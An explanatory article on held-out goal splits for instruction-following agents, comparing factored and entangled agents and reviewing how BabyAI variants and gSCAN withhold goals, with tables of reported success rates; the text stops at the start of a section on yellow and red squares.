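# Held-out goal splits: testing whether an agent can pursue a goal it was never trained on

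## What a held-out goal split is meant to show

A held-out goal split tests whether an artificial agent that follows instructions can pursue goals it was never trained on. The designer lists the goals the agent could receive, trains it on some of them, and tests it on the rest. An agent that does well on the held-out goals has probably learned something about goals in general and something about its world, and can combine the two. An agent that does badly may have learned only a separate habit for each training goal. Both agents can behave identically on the training goals, so the designer can't distinguish them by testing on those goals alone.

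### Agents, goals and environments

An environment consists of states, actions and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and describes a goal as a set of states to reach, with a time condition such as "next" or "eventually". For example, "go to the red square" means eventually reaching one of the states where the agent is at a red square.

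A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes both an observation and a goal as input, written π(a | s, g), where a is the action, s the observation and g the goal. The goal is often given as text. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a gridworld in which the agent receives, at every step, a view of the 7-by-7 patch of cells in front of it and an instruction such as "open the door on your left". If the instruction changes but the view stays the same, a good agent should act differently.

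The notation doesn't guarantee that what the agent learns for one goal helps with another. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes two designs: a separate learned function for each goal, or one function that takes the goal as an input and generalises across goals. Most instruction-following agents use the single-function design, but one large network can still learn many unrelated behaviours for different goals.

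### Factored and entangled agents

In a factored agent the goal, the knowledge of the world and the planning are separable, so that a new goal can go in and the rest still works. Schematically,

π(a | s, g) = Plan(P̂, s, G(g)),

where G turns the words of the goal into a set of states to reach, P̂ is the agent's own estimate of the transition rule, and Plan picks an action that leads towards those states. Given a goal it never practised, a factored agent should work out which states count as success and head for them.

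An entangled agent has learned its behaviour for each goal as a unit. It is in effect a list of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₖ, one per practised goal, and the goal input only selects one of them. A new goal has no policy on the list, so the agent will most likely repeat the behaviour it learned for a practised goal with similar words or a similar scene.

Psychologists made much the same distinction in animals long before anyone trained a neural network. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world. They recall a classic test for telling a goal from a habit, in which experimenters let a rat learn its way to water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat gives up the old spot after minimal training, that is evidence that it has a goal, while continuing to go there suggests a habit.

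They also explain why an entangled agent cannot cover a new goal just by blending its habits. Suppose a rat has one good route that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes can send it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that first combines the goals and then plans takes a route that collects all three.

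*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research, offers one candidate for what entanglement might look like inside a network. The agent had about five million weights and played Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game. Its goals came from the game's rewards, with no instruction. The author trained simple classifiers to read the agent's current goal from its internal activity, and they did no better than classifiers that read the raw observation. Transplanting weights worked better. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights from a version fine-tuned on a single objective was enough to make the original agent as good at that objective as the fine-tuned version. But each objective had its own set of weights, and the author found no common place to write in an arbitrary goal. The result is discouraging for the proposal that inspired the work. *How To Go From Interpretability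 To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) suggests aligning an AI system by finding its internal search process and pointing that process at a different target, which assumes the system is factored enough to have such a process.

One might hope to skip the split and infer a factored agent from competence alone. Richens and colleagues prove a result that goes part of the way. Suppose that, for every goal built from up to n sub-goals in sequence, an agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then its policy alone determines an estimate of the transition rule whose error satisfies

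|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

So an agent that is competent at long enough chains of sub-goals must have learned a model of its world, whatever its architecture or training. The theorem is of limited help for the tests here, because its bound is empty at n = 1, and "go to the red square" is a goal with n = 1. It also doesn't distinguish practised goals from unpractised ones, so an agent that had drilled every goal on the list would satisfy it too.

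A real agent can be partly factored and partly entangled. It could have one general skill for walking to any chosen spot and still rely on a memorised table to match phrases to objects. "Factored" and "entangled" are best read as the ends of a range, and the split is a way to find where an agent fails.

### Sixteen goals, four of them held out

An example world has four colours, four shapes and one kind of instruction, "go to the [colour] [shape]". The colours and shapes are the components of a goal, and a pairing such as "red" with "square" is a combination. The designer holds out four of the sixteen combinations.

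| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | train | test | train | train |
| **green** | test | train | train | train |
| **blue** | train | train | train | test |
| **yellow** | train | train | test | train |

Each colour and each shape still appears in three training goals. The agent has been trained to go to red circles, red triangles and red stars, and to squares in three other colours, but never to a red square.

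With this world a designer could run three quite different tests, all of which a careless summary might call "generalisation".

| Test | Factored agent | Entangled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Practised goal in a new room ("go to the blue square", furniture moved) | should pass | should pass, if its habit covers new layouts |
| New combination ("go to the red square") | should pass | should fail, apart from luck |
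| New component ("go to the purple square") | should fail, apart from luck | should fail, apart from luck |

A test is informative only if the two kinds of agent would score differently on it, and of these three tests only the red square meets that standard. Both kinds would usually succeed in a new room, even if the designer generates thousands of rooms, because a habit like "turn until the blue square is ahead, then walk" works in nearly all of them. Both would usually fail with the purple square, because even an agent that separates goals from planning can't know what "purple" means unless it learned the word elsewhere or can guess by elimination.

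What a pass shows also depends on what else is in the room. If the red square is the only object, any agent that walks up to things will pass. BabyAI's simplest level is like this, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent can solve it without understanding any language. A useful room contains distractors, which are objects the agent may mistake for the target. Here, that means at least a red circle and a blue square. The more distractors there are, the less likely an agent is to pass by luck. Robotics researchers sometimes test both with and without distractors. *Learning Action Manifold with Multi-view Latent Priors for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports tests on colour-object combinations absent from training, such as putting an orange cup on a red block, once with only the objects in the instruction on the table and once with familiar distractors added.

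### How much of the goal the agent has already met

"Held out" can mean several things, depending on the agent's exposure to actual red squares in training. The words "red" and "square" occur in training in every case.

In the most lenient kind of split, the agent has walked to red squares many times in training, but no instruction has called them red. The instruction was "go to the square", and the only square in the room was red. At the test, only the phrase "red square" is new. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) treats yellow squares this way in its gridworld benchmark, gSCAN. Yellow squares are the target in 16,725 training examples, and the instructions never mention their colour.

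With less exposure, the object appears only as background. This is how gSCAN treats red squares, which the agent sees during training but never has as its target. The agent can learn what a red square looks like, but because going to one was always wrong, the rule "never go to a red square" fits the training data perfectly.

In the most extreme split, red squares never appear in training. A failure here is the hardest to interpret, because the agent may have trouble recognizing a red square, whether or not it can pursue a new goal.

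Exposure during training already mattered in SCAN, the text-only ancestor of these splits. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump left twice" into a string of action symbols. Trained on a random 80% of the 20,910 commands, the best network correctly translated 99.8% of the rest. But when "jump" appeared in training only as a bare command, the best network correctly translated 1.2% of the commands that combined it with other words. For "turn left", also shown only as a bare command, the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attributed the difference to exposure, since the symbol for turning left also occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left".

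A designer can at least report how much training exposed the agent to parts of each held-out goal. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) describes a robot benchmark that withholds ten pairings of a place to pick up a bowl with a place to put it down. For each pairing, the paper lists how many training tasks share the pick-up location and how many share the destination.

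### Scores, and what can spoil them

Two measures are common. The success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the task within a step limit, by any route. Exact match is the share in which the agent's entire action sequence is correct, so one wrong step, even near the end, makes the whole case a failure.

A high score can come from a shortcut, a rule that is simpler than the intended one but still works on the data at hand. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned to use position instead of shape. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the arrangement changed.

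A high score can also come from leakage, which happens when a supposedly held-out combination reaches the agent before the test. In the sixteen-goal world, one training instruction such as "go to the blue circle, then the red square" would be enough to cause it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that leakage is as important a problem as overfitting and often a harder one in practice.

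Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, point out that a low score may be due to the training data, in which case no learner could have done better. A fair split is one whose training data contain enough information to single out the intended answer on the test. Their formal definition requires the training data to show each step of the computation on every input that step can receive. The sixteen-goal split can meet this requirement if we treat the agent as checking each object once for colour and once for shape, then going to the object that passes both checks. Training covers all four outcomes of the two checks, provided the rooms also include objects that match in colour only, in shape only, and in neither.

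A held-out goal split can easily be unfair, as an experiment with a sixteen-goal grid shows. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, to pick up a cube in one of four colours and put it on a plate in one of four colours. They demonstrated only the four same-colour pairs and held out the other twelve for testing. In simulation, standard fine-tuning of the full model gave success rates of about 99 to 100% on the demonstrated pairs and 1 to 8% on the rest. On a real robot, one of the models succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on demonstrated pairs and 9 of 60 on new ones.

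This may well be entanglement, but when the demonstrations contain only same-colour pairs, "put the cube on the plate that matches it" fits them just as well as "put the cube on the plate in the instruction". In one trial, the real robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate, but it picked up the blue cube and put it on the blue plate. Either an entangled agent or a factored agent that had learned the matching rule would do that.

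Yang and colleagues have a second result that is harder to explain away. They tested four publicly released models on a tabletop scene where the models had been trained to move the bowl to three different places and the wine bottle to two, so no matching rule was available. The models' mean success rates fell from 89–97% on the six practised pick-and-place tasks to 2–51% on five new pairings of the same objects and destinations. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, one model put it on the rack, which was a task from its training. Across all four models, when a failed attempt ended in a practised task, that task almost always shared its object or destination with the instruction, as one would expect if the agent picks the practised task most similar to the instruction.

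## BabyAI: familiar instructions in new layouts, and goals later held out

BabyAI is a gridworld in which an agent follows typed instructions. Its standard test mostly measures whether the agent can follow familiar instructions in rooms it has never seen, although it looks like a test of new goals. In the smaller levels, the agent has practised every instruction thousands of times. Several groups have since altered BabyAI to hold goals out. Their agents' success rates range from 0 to 100%, partly because the groups built their splits differently.

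### How BabyAI generates a mission

A BabyAI world is one or more rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. Each task, which Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call a mission, pairs an instruction with a starting arrangement of the world. A program checks whether the agent's actions satisfied the instruction. If the instruction is "go to a red door", the agent can go to any red door.

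The instructions come from a small grammar. An object description has an article ("the" or "a"), an optional colour, a type of object, and an optional location such as "on your left". With six colours or none and four locations or none, each type has 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions. A clause can take one of four forms:

- "go to" any of the four types, 280 clauses
- "pick up" a ball, box or key, 210 clauses
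- "open" a door, 70 clauses
- "put" a ball, box or key "next to" anything, 210 × 280 = 58,800 clauses

That makes 59,360 single clauses. Two clauses can also be joined with "and", which brings the total to N = 59,360 + 59,360² ≈ 3.5 × 10⁹. Any two of these N instructions can be linked by "then" or "after", so the language contains N + 2N² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, the figure Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues give.

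Almost all of that variety comes from chaining clauses. The world has only 18 kinds of portable object (three types in six colours), so the number of possible instructions far exceeds the number of different things an agent must learn to look for.

BabyAI has 19 levels, each with its own subset of the grammar and its own kind of world. The easiest, GoToObj, has one object in one room. The hardest, BossLevel, uses the whole language in a maze of nine rooms with locked doors.

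A scripted "bot" can solve any mission and supplies the demonstrations. It breaks an instruction into subgoals such as "go next to an object of this type and colour", remembers which cells it has seen, and navigates by shortest-path search. The bot is a factored agent, so it could handle a colour-type pair it had never received before. But a network that imitates the bot is trained only on the bot's actions, so it won't necessarily be organised the same way.

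### What the 2018 test measured

For each level, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a network on a million demonstrations, then tested it on 512 validation missions from that level. The success rate was at least 99% on every single-room level and 77% on BossLevel.

In GoToLocal, where the network scored 99.8%, the agent stands in a room with several objects and receives an instruction of the form "go to the red ball". *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (Spilsbury and Ilin, 2022) counts 36 possible instructions in this level, one for each combination of two articles, six colours and three object types. If the generator spreads a million demonstrations evenly, each instruction gets about 28,000, so the chance that a validation mission contains an unpractised instruction is effectively zero, and only the layout is new.

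Even the layouts are less new than they seem. The room has 36 floor cells. The agent can start on any of them, facing in any of four directions, with the target on any of the other 35, which makes 36 × 4 × 35 = 5,040 arrangements of agent and target. Each of the 18 kinds of target gets about 55,600 demonstrations, enough to cover every arrangement around eleven times. The test layouts differ mostly in where the distractors are. Both an entangled agent with 18 separate habits and a factored agent could score 99.8% here.

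An agent can solve some levels without the instruction. GoToObj, as noted earlier, is one of them, so a blind baseline, an agent that never receives the instruction, could match the 100% score on that level. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues list the skills that each level requires, and they mark no language skill for GoToObj or three other levels. In two of those three, the target is always the red ball.

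In BossLevel, by contrast, a million demonstrations can cover only a small fraction of the possible instructions, so many validation instructions are probably new as whole sentences, although their parts are familiar. The missions are also much longer, with demonstrations averaging 84 steps, compared with 5 in GoToLocal. The network failed 23% of missions, possibly because of unfamiliar sentences, long routes, locked doors or all three.

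Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues designed these experiments to measure how much teaching an agent needs, not to test it on new goals. They found that GoToLocal took roughly 150,000 to 190,000 demonstrations to reach 99%. Their evidence that current methods "scale and generalize poorly" on such tasks was the amount of data required.

### Objects first, instruction second

BabyAI's generator places the objects first and then chooses an instruction to suit them, which complicates holding out goals. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) found in *FOSSIL* that, because of this order, many missions in a level don't require the skill the level is supposed to test. An agent can complete some missions in the location levels without understanding "on your left", and some maze missions without crossing the maze.

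The same thing can happen with colours. Suppose the generator fills a room with a red ball, a blue key and a grey box, then picks the ball as the target. An agent that understands "ball" and ignores "red" will pass.

The generator also has no setting to exclude a particular goal, such as a yellow ball, so the researcher has to generate missions and throw some away. If only the target matters, holding out one of the 18 pairs means discarding about one mission in 18. Many more have to be discarded if the held-out object must also be absent from the background. In a room of eight objects drawn at random, the chance that a particular pair is absent is (17/18)⁸, or about 63%. The chance that six particular pairs are all absent is (12/18)⁸, or about 4%. McCallum and colleagues likewise say that filtering scales poorly beyond one or two attributes.

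### What the filters miss

One way to hold out goals is to filter on their attributes. McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues did this for eight levels in *Is Feedback All You Need?* (2023). They held out yellow boxes as the object to find or move, blue balls as the stationary object in "put … next to …", and the location "on your right". They also held out starting positions in the top left of the room and rooms smaller than 8 by 8.

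Their instructions always include both a colour and a type, so a yellow box can't become a training goal through an instruction that only says "a box". It can still be in the room while the agent looks for something else, which gives the agent the same background exposure as with red squares in gSCAN.

Another option is to filter on the words of the instruction. In *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually split BabyAI by random seed, the number from which the generator builds a mission. New seeds give new layouts. To get new goals, Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues reserved for testing every seed whose instruction contained any of several listed strings. For four levels, the list was "red box", "green ball", "purple key", "yellow box", "blue ball"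 and "grey key".

A string filter is easy to write, but it can let held-out goals into training because the same goal can be worded in several ways. The clearest case is OpenDoorsOrder, a level about opening doors in the right order. One held-out string is "open the blue door, then open the yellow door". The level also generates instructions with "after", such as "open the yellow door after you open the blue door". This instruction has the same goal but contains none of the held-out strings, so it stays in training.

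Three of the four main agents that Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues compared scored 98 to 100% on this level's test. They may have carried out the same sequences in training, under the reversed wording. The fourth agent scored 1%, though it had done far better on the training instructions. If it did learn the reversed wording, that didn't help it with the original wording, as one would expect if it had tied its behaviour to particular sentences.

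Articles cause a similar problem in Synth, a level that mixes several verbs. The held-out list for Synth includes "go to the red box", but the level also generates "go to a red box". Neither that instruction nor "pick up the red box" is on the list, so the agent can get plenty of practice at walking up to red boxes during training. At most, the combination of "go to" with "the red box" is new at the test.

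Held-out goals can also enter the training data because the grammar makes colour optional. In levels that use this option, a filter that removes instructions containing "green ball" keeps "pick up a ball". If the only ball in the room is green, the demonstration still shows an agent fetching a green ball. The split is then of the most lenient kind described earlier. To prevent this, a designer has to check which object each demonstration ends at, as well as the wording of the instruction.

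### Passing by trial and error

Even when the held-out goals are filtered out of training, an agent can succeed at them without identifying the target object. In a small room, an agent that visits one object after another will eventually reach the right one. Spilsbury and Ilin prevented this by requiring the agent to perform a "done" action when it reaches its target. If it performs the action in front of any other object, the episode ends with no reward.

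Without such a rule, the number of steps an agent takes can reveal this. In the original setup, the reward for a successful mission is 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps taken and n_max the limit. On PutNextLocal, a single-room "put … next to …" level, Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues tested an agent with no network for processing its observations before they reach its memory. It succeeded in 93% of the held-out missions, with a mean reward of 0.53, while their best agent succeeded in 99%, with a mean reward of 0.82. If they kept the original formula, the weaker agent averaged about 48% of the permitted steps in successful missions, and the best agent about 19%.

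The weaker agent may have been searching, or it may have moved inefficiently. It was about as slow on practised goals, so the new goals don't explain its slowness. But the two agents differed far more than their success rates of 93% and 99% suggest.

In the 2023 study by McCallum and colleagues, an agent with no access to the goal beat one that had it. They trained their agents on recordings of random behaviour, which contain very few successes in the harder levels. One agent received the instruction. Another received no instruction, only written feedback on its actions during training, such as "You can't move forward while you're facing the wall", and a meaningless constant in place of that feedback during testing. This second agent scored about 5 percentage points higher than the instructed agent on both familiar and held-out kinds of mission.

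The scoring probably helped, because McCallum and colleagues measured the share of sub-goals completed, so an agent could earn partial credit by wandering past the right object. They were testing whether feedback helps agents learn, and the comparison is informative about that. But it provides little evidence about new goals, because there is no sign that the instructed agent made much use of its instruction.

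### Agents that match colour and shape separately

Spilsbury and Ilin's split is easier to interpret. They used GoToLocal and held out one object type for each colour: the red ball, green box, blue key, purple ball, grey box and yellow key. The training goals still paired each colour with two types and each type with four colours. They filtered out both "a red ball" and "the red ball", and the instructions always include the colour. They also collected the same number of demonstrations for each goal. Their procedure does not remove red balls from the background.

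Their agent has one part that finds the target and another that plans a route to it. The first part gives every cell of the grid a score,

S(cell) = ∏ₐ σ( α Σ_w c_a · g_w + β ),

where a runs over the attributes of the cell, such as colour and type, and w over the words of the instruction. The vector c_a represents the cell's value for that attribute, g_w represents a word, and their product is large when the two match. The function σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1, and α and β are two learned numbers.

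Because the formula multiplies the results for each attribute, a cell scores highly only if its colour matches some word and its type matches some word. For "red ball", the agent must have learned that "red" goes with red things and "ball" with balls, which it can do without ever having had a red ball as its target. During training, a penalty pushes unneeded links between words and attributes towards zero, so "box", for example, doesn't become associated with blue.

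Spilsbury and Ilin compared this target finder with four others trained on the same data. The scores below measure how well the predicted target cells matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Target finder | Practised pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Sparse attention, attributes not separated | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Separate attributes, no sparsity penalty | 0.891 | 0.739 |
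| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Separate attributes with sparsity penalty | 0.951 | 0.951 |

FiLM is a type of network layer in which the instruction rescales and shifts the features extracted from the scene. The FiLM network was nearly perfect on practised pairs, where it did better than Spilsbury and Ilin's own design. On held-out pairs its success rate was close to zero, probably worse than picking an object at random. It seems to have learned that red balls are never the answer, which was true throughout its training. If it had only failed to learn about red balls, it should sometimes have picked the right object by chance.

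The transformer, the standard architecture behind language models, did much better on the held-out pairs, even though its design did not include the separation. In tests of complete agents, however, it needed a lot of data to generalise. With 50 demonstrations per goal, the agent with separate parts about matched the ordinary designs' best performance on practised goals, which took them about 2,500 demonstrations per goal to reach. It did as well on the held-out goals.

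Spilsbury and Ilin gave their agent a lot of help. The agent sees the whole room at once, and its input lists each object's colour and type separately, so it never has to work out from pixels that an object is both red and round. It also can't handle instructions with more than one goal. Their result still shows that a factored agent can pass this split, so an unfair test doesn't explain why the other designs failed.

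The agent that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained in 2018 also used FiLM layers, and it scored above 99% on new layouts in single rooms. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues trained a similar FiLM agent by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own attempts. It succeeded in 9% of held-out missions, averaged over six levels. An agent that added the instruction later, after its memory stage, averaged 74%. Their own design applies one of several small learned rules to each part of the scene and brings in the instruction at the memory stage. It averaged 97%.

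The reasons for the FiLM agent's 9% differ by level. On ActionObjDoor, a single-room level with three verbs, the agent failed to generalise, with a mean reward of about 0.74 on training missions and 0.04 on held-out ones. On PutNextLocal the difference was only 0.04, because the agent had hardly learned the training goals either. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues also ran each agent only twice per level, which is few for reinforcement learning.

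FiLM doesn't explain all of this, because *Learning Planning Abstractions from Language* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used FiLM in a planning agent and got the opposite result. A language model first breaks the training instructions into verbs and object properties. The agent then learns to predict which actions are possible and what state they lead to, and it searches for a sequence of actions that ends in the goal. The paper withheld data involving red keys and tested the agent on goals that involved them, in worlds where it may have to open several locked doors.

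Two conventional agents, built from similar FiLM networks, scored nearly perfectly on training tasks but 0% on the red-key goals. They still scored 0% when a script did the walking and they only had to choose steps such as "pick up the yellow key". The planning agent scored 27%, or 91% with scripted walking. Liu and colleagues credit FiLM with helping the planner treat colour and type as separate concepts, but the conventional agents had FiLM too, so it can't be enough on its own to reach the held-out goals.

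The red key is an unusual object to withhold because in BabyAI it is also a tool that unlocks red doors. If no training data involve red keys, the agent never trains on them as a goal and never learns what they open. A mission that required the agent to unlock a red door would test it on both the new goal and the missing knowledge. Withholding a ball would avoid this, since a ball doesn't open anything.

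### New rules with familiar goals

Cao, Wang and colleagues hold out something else in *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*. Their version of BabyAI, BabyAI++, has coloured floor tiles that affect the agent when it steps on them. A "trap" tile ends the episode, a "sticky" tile takes three actions to leave, and another kind swaps the effects of turning left and right. The effect of each colour can change from one episode to the next, so a short text tells the agent what each colour currently does.

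BabyAI++ leaves some pairings of colour and effect out of training. In one level, the agent trains with blue tiles that are traps or that swap left and right, but never with slippery blue tiles. The instruction can be familiar, such as "go to the red ball". In the earlier notation, Plan(P̂, s, G(g)), the goal g stays the same and the agent has to adjust P̂, its estimate of how the world responds. So BabyAI++ is a useful test of whether an agent's knowledge of the world is separable, but it doesn't test new goals.

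Cao and colleagues report that existing methods did much worse on unseen pairings, and that their own method improved on them by matching each sentence of the text to the tiles it describes. However, their test set contains all the pairings, including the practised ones, so the scores don't measure performance on unseen pairings alone. If half the test episodes used only practised pairings, an agent could score 50% by solving all of those and none of the others.

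Because the generator scatters the tiles at random, an agent may also often be able to succeed by walking around every coloured tile, whatever the text says. Reporting the unseen pairings separately would fix the first problem. Preventing this shortcut would require rooms where the only route to the target crosses a coloured tile.

### BabyAI-XGen: the instruction first

*FOSSIL* also introduced BabyAI-XGen, which reverses BabyAI's order of generation by sampling the instruction first and then building the scene around it. A designer can exclude an object from the instructions, the background or both. The designer can also add look-alike distractors, one for each attribute in the goal's description. For a yellow ball, these would be another yellow object and another ball.

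For their main test of new combinations, McCallum and colleagues (2025) kept yellow balls out of training, both as goals and as distractors. No training instruction could therefore refer to one, however it was worded, but this made the split the most extreme kind. The agent also works from images, with no separate list of colours and types.

They trained transformers to imitate demonstrations. The plain version learned only from good demonstrations by a planning program. For the other versions, about two thirds of the demonstrations contained random mistakes that the planner then corrected. Some of these versions also received feedback, either as small rewards along the way or as sentences stating, for example, that the agent had picked up the wrong object. All versions had the same base architecture. The table gives success rates in per cent.

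| What is new at the test | Good demonstrations only | With mistakes, no feedback | With mistakes and rewards | With mistakes and sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-shape pair (yellow ball) | 16.9 | 15.1 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Colour (any yellow object) | 13.5 | 14.1 | 68.0 | 66.5 |
| Location ("left") | 4.9 | 2.8 | 19.7 | 13.8 |
| Longer sequences of instructions | 10.0 | 44.4 | 69.8 | 59.1 |
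| Larger layouts | 70.3 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| More obstacles | 82.2 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 88.3 |

The first column looks like a typical case of entanglement. The plain agent handles larger layouts (70.3%) and more obstacles (82.2%), but not a new pairing of colour and shape (16.9%) or a new location (4.9%).

These results aren't directly comparable, though. The agents in the layout and obstacle tests had trained on about 110,000 demonstrations, and those in the colour-shape test on about 34,000. In the layout tests the agent only had to pick things up, while the colour-shape test also included putting one object next to another. The layout tests used only obstacles as distractors, whereas the yellow balls had look-alikes near them. So the layout tests mostly measure whether the agent can reach the target, while the colour-shape test also measures target identification (working out which object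 the instruction refers to).

More basically, it's unclear how well the plain agent did on goals it had practised, and a low score on a held-out goal is evidence of entanglement only if the agent can do the practised ones. One table in the paper gives results for "in-distribution" missions, which should mean familiar goals in new rooms. Its figures for the agents trained with mistakes are 15.1% without feedback, 69.6% with rewards and 68.0% with sentences, exactly the same as the figures for yellow balls. The caption may be wrong, but if it's right, agents without feedback were about as bad at practised goals as at new ones, and there is no generalisation gap to explain.

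The score rose to about 70% with the same base architecture, so the architecture can't be what kept the plain agent at 17%. The mistakes in the demonstrations weren't enough on their own, because the score stayed at 15% without feedback. Model size made little difference for agents without feedback, which scored between 12 and 15% at about 10, 30 and 90 million parameters. Quadrupling the training data raised the plain agent's score by only about 4 points. A single reward at the end of the mission had almost no effect (13.7%), while rewards for each completed sub-goal brought the score to 69.5%.

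In the second row of the table, the agents had never seen anything yellow in training, yet those with feedback scored almost as well on yellow objects in general as they did on yellow balls. Feedback may have taught the agents to treat "yellow" and "ball" as separate components, but this result is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because even an agent that separates color from object type should usually fail on a color it has never seen.

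Elimination could explain some of this. If an agent knows the other five colours, an unfamiliar word probably refers to the object with the unfamiliar colour. The instructions also pass through a text encoder pretrained on ordinary language, which gives the agent some information about the word "yellow" even though nothing in its training connected the word with yellow pixels.

The agents kept receiving feedback while they were being scored, which may have helped them. An agent that is told whether it has found the right object can search for it without understanding "yellow ball" in advance. When McCallum and colleagues removed the feedback sentences on familiar kinds of mission, the performance of agents trained with sentences alone collapsed. Only agents that also had rewards, and had learned to predict the coming feedback, kept most of their performance.

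McCallum and colleagues checked whether agents were searching by picking things up at random. They ended the episode as a failure whenever an agent picked up a distractor. The agents trained with feedback did about as well as before, while the plain agent fell to 70% of its earlier score. So the agents trained with feedback weren't searching this way, at least on the practised goals used in the check.

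But an agent may be able to find the right object without picking anything up. In the 2023 version of the feedback program, which the 2025 version extends, an agent on its way to pick up an object gets praise as soon as it faces the right one. If the newer program does the same, an agent can walk up to each object in turn until it gets praise, then pick that object up, and it would pass the stricter check too. Testing the same agents on yellow balls with all feedback switched off would show how much of the 70% comes from what they learned in training.

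## gSCAN: eight ways to hold out an instruction

gSCAN is a gridworld benchmark that Ruis and colleagues designed around held-out tests. Researchers had to add held-out goals to BabyAI afterwards, by filtering its missions, but gSCAN comes with eight splits, each with its own kind of novelty. Seven of them share a training set, so a researcher can train one network and see which kinds of novelty it handles. An ordinary network from 2020 handled one of the eight. A year later, a transformer scored 99% or more on four.

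### The task

Each example pairs an instruction with a 6-by-6 grid that contains the agent and 2 to 12 objects. Each object is a circle, square or cylinder in one of four colours and one of four sizes. The network receives a list of properties for each cell, such as "red", "square" and "size 2", so it doesn't have to recognise objects from pixels.

An instruction has a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description and sometimes an adverb. The description always names a shape and may add a colour and a size word ("small" or "big"). Three shapes, five colour options (four colours or none) and three size options give 45 descriptions. The four adverbs change how the agent moves. "Cautiously", for example, means looking both ways before each step. With three verbs and five adverb options (four adverbs or none), there are 675 possible instructions.

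The network receives the grid once, at the start, and has to output every action before the agent takes any. The actions are walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. The output must match the target sequence exactly, so the agent can't pass by visiting one object after another, as it could in some BabyAI tests.

When told to push or pull an object, the agent has to keep moving it until it meets a wall or another object. Objects of size 1 and 2 are light and move one cell per push, while objects of size 3 and 4 are heavy and need two pushes per cell. The input doesn't include an object's weight, so the network has to learn this rule from demonstrations.

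The generator starts from the instruction and builds the scene around it, as BabyAI-XGen later did. Exactly one object fits the description. If the instruction includes "small", the generator also places a larger object of the same shape (and the same colour, if the instruction includes one), so the target is always small relative to another object in the scene.

### Two training sets and nine tests

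The main training set has 367,933 examples. Ruis and colleagues count an average of 177 different scenes per instruction, which works out to about 430 distinct instructions out of the 675. The second training set, used only for the length test, has 180,301 examples on a 12-by-12 grid. These training examples need at most 15 actions, while the test examples need up to 47.

The baseline is a recurrent network that reads the instruction, attends to parts of the grid and produces one action at a time. Ruis and colleagues trained it three times on each set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three runs.

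| Split | Withheld from training | Still in training | Baseline exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Particular scenes only | Every instruction in the test | 97.69 ± 0.22 |
| Yellow squares | Instructions that call a yellow square "yellow" | Yellow squares as targets under other names, 16,725 times | 54.96 ± 39.39 |
| Red squares | Red squares as targets | Red squares in the background | 23.51 ± 21.82 |
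| New direction | Targets to the south-west | Targets in the other seven directions | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Small circles | Size-2 circles as the answer to "small" | The same circles under names like "green circle" or "big circle", 29,966 times | 35.02 ± 2.35 |
| Heavy squares | Pushing size-3 squares | Pulling them, 7,656 times; pushing other size-3 objects, 32,738 times | 92.52 ± 6.75 |
| New adverb | All but one example of "cautiously" | The other three adverbs | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
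| Adverb with a new verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | "Pull", 68,700 times; "while spinning", 66,229 times | 22.70 ± 4.59 |
| Length | Sequences of more than 15 actions | Shorter sequences for every instruction | 2.10 ± 0.05 |

Only some of these splits literally hold out an instruction. The phrase "yellow square" is new at test time, but the agent has practised "walk to the small circle" and "push the square" many times, and only their pairing with a particular scene is new. The yellow-square, red-square and small-circle splits test whether the agent can identify its target, while the new-direction and adverb splits mainly test how it moves once it knows the target.

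### Yellow squares and red squares

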